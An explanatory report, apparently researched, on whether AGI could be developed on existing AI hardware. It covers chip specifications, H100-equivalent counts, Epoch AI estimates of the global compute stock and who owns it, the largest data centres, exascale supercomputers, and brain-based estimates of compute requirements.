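# Can AGI Be Developed on Existing Hardware, and How Does Hardware Shape the Race Between AI Powers?

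## What would it mean to develop AGI on existing hardware?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies develop today's leading AI systems on hundreds of thousands of specialised processors installed in data centres, and the United States and China both treat these processors as a strategic good. AI forecasters ask whether the processors already installed would be enough to develop AGI, without newer or additional ones. A related question is how the very unequal distribution of this hardware affects the rivalry between the two countries.

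The definition above includes desk work but not manual labour. Some writers instead require a single system to match specialists in every occupation, while others require only the ability to do most jobs that a person can do remotely. A less demanding definition probably requires less hardware, so two forecasters who seem to disagree about chips may be using different definitions of AGI.

"Existing hardware is enough for AGI" is ambiguous in a second way, which causes more trouble. It can mean that existing chips could *run* a finished AGI program, that they could *train* an AGI if somebody already knew the method, or that they could support the experiments researchers would need to *discover* the method. These tasks require different amounts of computing power ("compute") and, to some extent, different kinds of machine.

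### What an AI chip does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware.) A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is rated in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

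Most comparisons start from Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. *Chip Specifications*, a table from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second (about 2×10^15) with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Chip comparisons can mislead if they mix these "dense" ratings with ratings that assume the chip can skip zeros in the model. Nvidia's datasheet uses the second kind of rating, which doubles the 8-bit figure to 3,958 trillion.

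A chip's arithmetic speed is of little use if data reach the processor too slowly. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, just fits in that memory if each parameter is stored in one byte. To produce the next token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip must read every parameter once, which takes about 21 milliseconds, and do two operations with each, which takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the rated speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves many tokens, but each conversation also takes up memory. Memory bandwidth therefore tends to limit text generation, as SemiAnalysis notes in its comparison of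 Nvidia and AMD chips. Training mostly avoids this problem because it processes long stretches of known text in parallel and does far more arithmetic per reading.

### Where the compute goes

Training sets a model's parameters by running it on examples and correcting it. Inference runs the finished model. Experiments are everything researchers do to find out what to train, including running small-scale trials, generating artificial training data, and building models they never release. These categories overlap slightly, since reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, involves a good deal of inference during training.

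Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which covers both experiments and training. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a surprisingly small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the R&D compute spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings and estimated the cost of each released model's final run by pricing its computation at market rental rates. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, on a budget of about $5 billion, compared with $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. These estimates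 cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure shares of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs and after failed jobs, the final run's share of the computation is probably somewhat higher.

### Two formulas

How much arithmetic does a training run take? For a language model, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

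Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change. At each layer, it computes how the error changes with the layer's parameters and how it changes with the layer's inputs. Each of these requires about as much computation as the forward pass, which adds 4 operations per parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule is a heuristic. In many recent models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those active parameters count.

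On the supply side:

available compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI suggests 0.3 for large language models, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and the work cannot always be split evenly. At that utilisation, ten thousand H100s at the 16-bit rating deliver 10^4 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.3, or about 3×10^18 FLOP a second. The cluster would perform 2.3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and could train the 100-billion-parameter model in 23 days. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take the same cluster more than five years.

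Developers have increased most of these factors. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the past growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. Utilisation contributed little, rising only slightly among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates.

### How the three claims come apart

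The formulas show why a stock of chips might run an AGI it could never have trained. Generating one token takes 2 operations per parameter, so training the model in the example takes as much arithmetic as generating 30 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need about 19,000 years to generate that many. A group that bought, was given or stole the finished parameters could run the model on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

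Less obviously, hardware could be adequate to train an AGI but not to run it, at least if "run" means running at a useful speed and in useful numbers. Suppose a system matches skilled people only when it reasons at enormous length, or makes a thousand attempts at each task and keeps the best. The hardware that trained it might then support only a few slow copies, and the owner would have an AGI but much less labour than people expect from one.

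Discovering how to build a new model takes most of the compute, so hardware that could train AGI might not be enough to develop it. If the OpenAI proportion held for AGI (nobody knows whether it would), a developer with just enough hardware for the final run would need about nine times as much compute for the search, or much more time. A follower could skip much of the experimentation by learning from publications and rumours which methods work, or by training on the outputs of the leader's models. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share does not. The compute used in a final run is also a poor guide to the compute used in the whole effort. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although the total for developing it, including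 experiments, was likely higher.

Researchers might also establish a method for building AGI through thousands of small experiments, then extrapolate and find that the full-size training run needs more compute than anyone has. Small experiments can run on chips scattered across many sites, but a very large run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, and the delays grow with the number of chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) calculates that the best specialised links then available would allow runs of up to about 10^30 FLOP before delays start to reduce utilisation, with an absolute barrier near 10^31. Those ceilings are far above any run so far, so for now they matter less than the fact that the world's chips are spread across many buildings and owners. A discovery made with little compute might instead let the final run use little compute too. Hardware already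 installed could then support much more capable systems almost at once, a hopeful or alarming prospect known as a compute overhang.

### The H100-equivalent

Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) because a raw count would treat a 2022 processor and a 2025 one as equal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI says a company with a million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

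The conversion is only as good as the ratings. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for its Ascend 910C, the most important Chinese accelerator of 2025, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assume that it is twice the 16-bit one. On that assumption the 910C is worth roughly 0.8 H100e. Even with sound ratings, chips with the same H100e value can differ a great deal, as SemiAnalysis' specifications show (the H100e column is simple division):

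| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4-bit speed (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 | none |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | none |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 180 | 8 | 9,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 268 | 8 | 13,500 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 2.5 | 288 | 8 | 10,066 |

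The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory. Both count as one H100e, though the H200 is better for generating text. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. A total in H100e is therefore a fair measure of what a stock of chips could train and a rough one of what it could run. The gap between the two is also widening. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through many steps on their own) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

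The unit does not account for networking. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for it. An ordinary B200 server connects eight chips at 900 gigabytes a second each, but each chip's connection outside the server runs at 50 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's NVL72 rack extends the faster connection to 72 chips.

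A chip's performance also depends on its software. On paper, AMD's MI355X is faster than Nvidia's B200. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a blog post on benchmark results, reports that the MI355X does well with single optimisations but loses decisively when operators combine the most advanced ones, because AMD's software handles the combination badly. A country that switches to a new chip family faces the same sort of problem, which counts in H100e don't measure.

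### Stock and flow

"Existing hardware" means all the AI chips installed at a given date. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), though this figure counts chips delivered, some of which may not yet have a building or power. No single developer controls all of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. Whether existing hardware is enough to develop AGI therefore depends on whose hardware is meant, and the world total is relevant only to a project that could requisition all of it.

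The flow is the compute that factories add each year, and it is currently larger than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of that year was added during it. A country that held 30% of the world's stock at the start of the year and received no new chips would have ended the year with 10%, even if it lost none of its own.

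For that reason, rival states care about both the stock and the flow of chips. The stock determines what a country can train and run now, including in a crisis, when new deliveries might stop. The flow determines how long any lead lasts, and most policies target it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and with several allies it also controls exports of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which China would need to make more chips itself. These controls slow the growth of a rival's stock but don't remove the chips it already has. If those chips were enough to develop AGI, controls on new ones could still limit how many copies the rival could run, but they would come too late to stop it from developing AGI.

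## How much AI computing power is already installed?

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so the world's stock has to be estimated. Epoch AI believes its count is the most complete public one. Many claims about who could train which AI models rely on that count, so this section explains its method and weaknesses before giving the totals.

### From company revenue to a number of chips

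Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the total. To count them, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. The division sells all of Nvidia's mainstream AI chips, but not its gaming cards or its chips for self-driving cars. For each quarter, Epoch AI works out how much of the revenue from computing products came from each chip model, mostly using Nvidia's comments on its earnings. It then divides each model's revenue by a reported or estimated price to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the model's computing power in H100e. For example, using invented numbers, $10 billion of revenue from a chip that sells for $25,000 means 400,000 chips. If each chip equals 2.3 H100e, they add 920,000 H100e to the total.

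An error in the assumed price leads to an error in the chip count. If customers really paid 20% less than Epoch AI assumed, Nvidia shipped 25% more chips than estimated. Epoch AI can at least check its Nvidia count against some totals that the company has disclosed for its Hopper and Blackwell generations. There is less evidence for the other companies. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own use, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. The large data centres that house them provide a firm minimum, but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence. The count also includes AMD and Huawei.

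Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, from roughly two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. For a total of 20 million H100e, that range would be about 13 million to 30 million. The uncertainty in the total is probably smaller, because an overestimate for one chip can cancel an underestimate for another, but an error shared by many of the estimates would not cancel.

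The count leaves out chips from smaller designers. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest, so it misses older chips, and it doesn't subtract chips that have broken or been retired. But the stock has grown so fast that chips sold before 2024 made up only about a tenth of the total at the end of 2025, so the total would change little even if owners had scrapped all of them.

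### From 15 million to 20 million, and since

Epoch AI put global AI compute at more than 15 million H100e on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for the end of 2025. The January figure probably describes autumn 2025, because the Nvidia data behind it ran only through October and Epoch AI puts the chips sold by the end of September 2025 at about 16 million. The difference between the two totals therefore shouldn't be read as growth from January to May.

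Both totals count chips sold, including those not yet running. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said it took about three months to install chips. If the whole industry took one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it took two. CoreWeave later cut its installation time to weeks, but Nvidia may book a sale before the final customer receives the chips, so the actual delay between sale and use is unclear.

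The chips in the January count would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice New York City's average power consumption. Servers, networking and cooling would roughly double the total.

Epoch AI's older estimate is that the stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. That average includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for the new H100 and the computing capacity added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. Since 2024, Epoch AI finds, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, so the 3.3 figure is now probably too high as a forecast. The data also show hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation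 of chips, Rubin, arrives in quantity.

Epoch AI has not published a comparable total since its figure of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If that total kept growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, it would have reached roughly 40 to 45 million H100e by the end of September 2026. One data point suggests that the scale of this extrapolation is right. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or a tenth of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

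### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Analysts call companies that run data centres on this scale hyperscalers. Google had the most, about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100e. Meta had about 2.3 million.

Chip ownership does not show how much computing power each AI developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google owns a huge number of chips, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that pay for Google's own models. Google DeepMind, its laboratory, shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Meta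 also needs a large part of its chips to choose what appears in people's feeds.

Epoch AI estimates how much the five American developers with the most compute were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running.

| Developer | H100e in use (central estimate) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
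|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The OpenAI estimate is the best grounded, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the computing capacity it uses. This was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chip counts, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on long contracts. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation,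 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but is worth 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s or 1,210 if they are GB200s, so the estimate depends a good deal on the share of newer chips.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and the going rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electrical power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

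The figure for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon Trainiums and Google TPUs. Amazon's two big Trainium sites probably supplied it with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it also rented other chips, so a total above one million is plausible.

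The five central estimates total 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the running stock if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, which seems fair but relies on the shorter delay. Counting the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add up to five percentage points.

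Epoch AI does not fully break down the remainder. The likely uses include smaller language-model companies, services that run freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. A leading laboratory could get some of this compute by outbidding the current users, without anyone making new chips. Anthropic did something similar in 2026. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

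This kind of growth has a limit. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which these rates continue and two companies growing as fast as OpenAI start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

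### The largest sites

Counting chips from sales gives a total but not their locations, so to locate them researchers have to find the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

An earlier attempt shows how hard this is. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, news, existing rankings and Epoch AI's records of training runs for machines that could train large models. Each system had to stand on one contiguous campus, contain chips suited to AI, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its time. The moving threshold matters because a machine that was impressive in 2019 would be trivial in 2025. They found about 500 such systems from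 2019 to early 2025 and estimated that these held only 10% to 20% of total capacity. They based that estimate on chip production and sales, so a list of buildings like theirs can set a minimum for installed capacity but cannot be used as an independent check on the sales-based total.

The table lists the six largest sites at the end of May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the next expansion Epoch AI projected for each.

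| Site | Owner | Users | H100e by end of May 2026 | Next projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 | 840,000 (August 2026) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 | 820,000 (June 2026) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 | 1.1 million (July 2026) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 | 1.0 million (November 2026) |
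| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 | 890,000 (February 2027) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 | 740,000 (June 2026) |

In November 2026, Epoch AI described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. This is consistent with the projection of 1.1 million H100e but does not confirm the exact figure. New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100e, needed roughly $35 billion of capital and 1.1 gigawatts of power.

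The computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects that Google DeepMind will have a site with 2 million H100e in October 2027 and that Meta will have one with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Companies often miss construction dates, so projections that far ahead are closer to statements of what companies intend to build than to reliable forecasts.

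### What the whole stock could train in 100 days

The supply formula (chips × speed × utilisation × time) turns these counts into an amount of training. Suppose that every chip sold by the end of 2025 worked on one training run for 100 days. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 35% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run job. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The result is

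2×10^7 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 6×10^28 FLOP,

about 120 times the 5×10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Small changes to these assumptions matter little. Utilisation of 30% or 40%, the values that Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues respectively use, would give 5×10^28 or 7×10^28. Training with 8-bit numbers could at most double the result. Grok 4 is a less solid yardstick, since it is only the largest run that Epoch AI *knows* of, and there is little data on the private models that companies have trained since early 2025.

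Nobody could carry out this run, however. The figure falls quickly when the same calculation uses smaller, more realistic pools of chips.

| Pool of chips | H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 6.0×10^28 | 120 |
| Chips probably running at that date | 16 million | 4.8×10^28 | 97 |
| Chips used by the five leading American developers | 6.1 million | 1.9×10^28 | 37 |
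| Chips Google owned and probably had running | 4 million | 1.2×10^28 | 24 |
| Chips used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 5.3×10^27 | 11 |
| Colossus 2, as projected for July 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.3×10^27 | 7 |

The most obvious obstacle is that the 20 million H100e belong to many competing companies and to rival states. A government could perhaps requisition the chips on its own territory, but not those abroad.

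Even if one owner had all the chips, distance would be a problem, because the links between data centres are much slower than those inside them. Gathering the chips in one place would not fully solve it. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* estimates that, on its baseline assumptions, moving data between chips begins to lower utilisation significantly once a three-month run exceeds about 10^28 FLOP. Only the best specialised links between all the chips would raise that threshold to about 10^30, so a utilisation of 35% is optimistic for a run of 6×10^28. Training across several sites spares companies from having to find all the power in one place, and Pilz and colleagues expect more of it. But spreading a run over a few campuses designed for the purpose is far easier than spreading it over hundreds of buildings that weren't. Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends also need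 different software, and getting them to share one run efficiently would be a research project in itself.

Existing customers already use much of the installed computing power. OpenAI serves around one billion people with roughly half of its compute, and a company that switched off its products for 100 days would lose the income that pays for the chips. Cloud companies have contracts to honour, and even Colossus 2, the largest single site, has three users.

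Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Part of the gap arises because the comparison excludes the experiments developers run before a final training run.

At the end of 2025, a single company could probably have put at most a few times 10^27 FLOP into one training run, and only by stopping nearly everything else. A government that took over all five American developers might have reached 10^28 if training across many sites had worked well. Both figures will have risen since, roughly in proportion to the stock of installed computing power.

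These limits apply mainly to a single large training run. Small experiments and copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings and on different makes of chip. The computing power available for discovering a method for AGI, or for running many copies of an AGI, is therefore closer to everything a country or an alliance could gain access to. The main obstacles are who owns the chips and the customers already using them.

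If the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured continues, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would perform 2×10^22 16-bit operations a second, matching the combined rated speed of all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It would need about 9 gigawatts of power, more than any industrial facility has ever used. Pilz and colleagues consider power the most likely reason for the trend to break.

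### Exascale supercomputers

Governments own some of the world's most famous computers, which might matter in a race to AGI. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists five exascale machines, which sustain at least 10^18 operations a second on its standard test. The November 2026 list again ranks LineShine first (TOP500, 2026). LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in June and is the first system in China to lead it since 2017.

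The ranking is a poor guide to AI training. The standard test, High Performance Linpack, solves linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Simulations of the climate or an explosion often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a neural network requires much less precision, and developers now use 16 or 8 bits. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that do only this low-precision work. Linpack leaves those circuits largely idle, so a supercomputer can score well with few or none of them.

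TOP500 also reports a mixed-precision test, which lets machines do most of the calculation with shorter numbers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives both results (in units of 10^18 operations a second):

| Machine | Country | 64-bit test | Mixed-precision test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
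| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |

LineShine drops from first place to fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score. It contains about 45,000 Chinese-designed general-purpose processors and no separate accelerators, so it gains little from using shorter numbers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contains AMD accelerators that also suit AI.

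Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22% of the performance of xAI's original Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. El Capitan would therefore add about 44,000 H100e to the stock of AI compute. Scaling that figure by the mixed-precision scores gives about 30,000 H100e each for Aurora and Frontier and 21,000 for LineShine. These three estimates are rough because the mixed-precision test measures achieved speed on a set of equations, while H100e measures rated 8-bit speed. Frontier's estimate is probably too high, since its accelerators are from an older generation than the H100.

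Only an enormous error would change the conclusion. The three American machines together have around 100,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the projected size of Colossus 2 and about 0.5% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Under the assumptions of the 100-day calculation, El Capitan would need just over a year to repeat Grok 4's training run, and Colossus 2 would need about 15 days. Despite the attention its first place attracted, LineShine has perhaps 2% of the AI capacity of Colossus 2.

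A machine's absence from the list means even less than its rank, because owners submit their systems voluntarily and most of the big AI companies' data centres do not appear. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said in a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine, supposedly the world's fastest computer, would not be in the top five if the hyperscalers entered their systems. China had stopped submitting machines by 2023, after years of American export controls, so its place in the ranking before LineShine is a poor guide to the computing power it had. Industry analysts quoted in the same story thought that China entered LineShine to win recognition for its chip design.

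Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system from the earlier period, shows how difficult it can be to decide what counts as AI hardware. Its processors are mainly general-purpose, but they support 16-bit arithmetic, and little other information is public. Pilz and colleagues hesitantly included the system in their dataset because its theoretical performance put it among the ten fastest of its time. If its processors count as AI chips, it was the first system in the dataset with more than 100,000 of them.

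### From public to private machines

Government machines are marginal now, but one of them, Summit, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and was built for research across many sciences. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which a company had built to train and run commercial models and which had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

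Pilz and colleagues sorted the systems in their dataset by owner. Companies held less than 40% of total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. (Joint projects make up the remainder.) The performance of the leading public machines still grew 1.9-fold a year, but that of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, the performance of the leading company machines relative to the leading public ones grows about 1.4-fold a year, or nearly eightfold over six years.

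This trend is uncertain because the dataset covers only a tenth or a fifth of the world's machines. A single large addition could shift the shares noticeably, and coverage varies a great deal by owner. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity, for example, and none of Apple's. But governments publish much more about their computers than companies do, so the missing machines are mostly private, and the true shift toward private ownership is probably larger than the measured one. Epoch AI's later finding that five companies own 71% of all AI compute is consistent with this.

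Companies pulled ahead of public laboratories because their AI systems attracted customers and investors, and they used the money to buy larger machines and train better systems. Public laboratories depended on budgets that rose slowly. Governments, including their military and scientific agencies, can still rent computing capacity from companies or contract with them. But a government that tried to develop AGI on hardware it already owned would have very little computing power to work with, even in the United States. It would need the companies' cooperation or the legal power to use their machines without it.

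## How much computing power would AGI need?

Whether the computing power already installed is enough for AGI depends on how much AGI would need, which can't be measured directly because there is no agreed example of AGI. Forecasters instead base their estimates on the human brain, the only thing known to do everything AGI is supposed to do, or on the AI models that companies have already trained. The brain is a better guide to the computing power needed to run an AGI than to train one, because neuroscientists can at least count its parts.

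### How much arithmetic the brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the speed, in FLOP/s, that would let a computer do any cognitive task the brain can do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He looked for a speed that would be enough rather than the minimum, which is harder to estimate because a better design than the brain might need far less.

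Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), describes four methods of estimating that power. He relies most on adding up the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each one, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain.

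This range assumes that learning takes no more computation than ordinary signalling, and that the brain's many other chemical and electrical processes add little because they are slower or less precise. Both assumptions could be wrong. One group's detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modelling every one may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

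Carlsmith's second method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and scaling up from the neural networks that best predict its output gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith also scaled up from an image-recognition network, which gave about 10^15 to 10^16 on middle assumptions that he says he largely made up.

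The other two methods are rougher. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7×10^21 standard FLOP/s. Several experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower, though this figure isn't a strict ceiling because the brain may not work by operations that resemble FLOP. The last method compares how fast the brain and computers move information. One comparison suggested 10^14 FLOP/s or less and another suggested 10^16 to 3×10^17, but Carlsmith had not checked either.

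In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. A single H100 is rated at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so reaching 10^21 would take about a million of them.

### Would one gaming card be enough?

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues for a low estimate. The AGI Byrnes has in mind could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. He also assumes that the method for building it has been widely known for about three years, so engineers have had time to make it efficient. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top graphics card of the time, could run this AGI at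 human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes, but thinks 10^14 synapses is a better estimate than 10^15 and that one FLOP per spike is plenty, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He also argues that a programmer who understood how the brain learns wouldn't simulate neurons at all, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that not simulating neurons would save a further factor of 100, though he says he is not justifying that number. He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit, slightly above the 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 can do.

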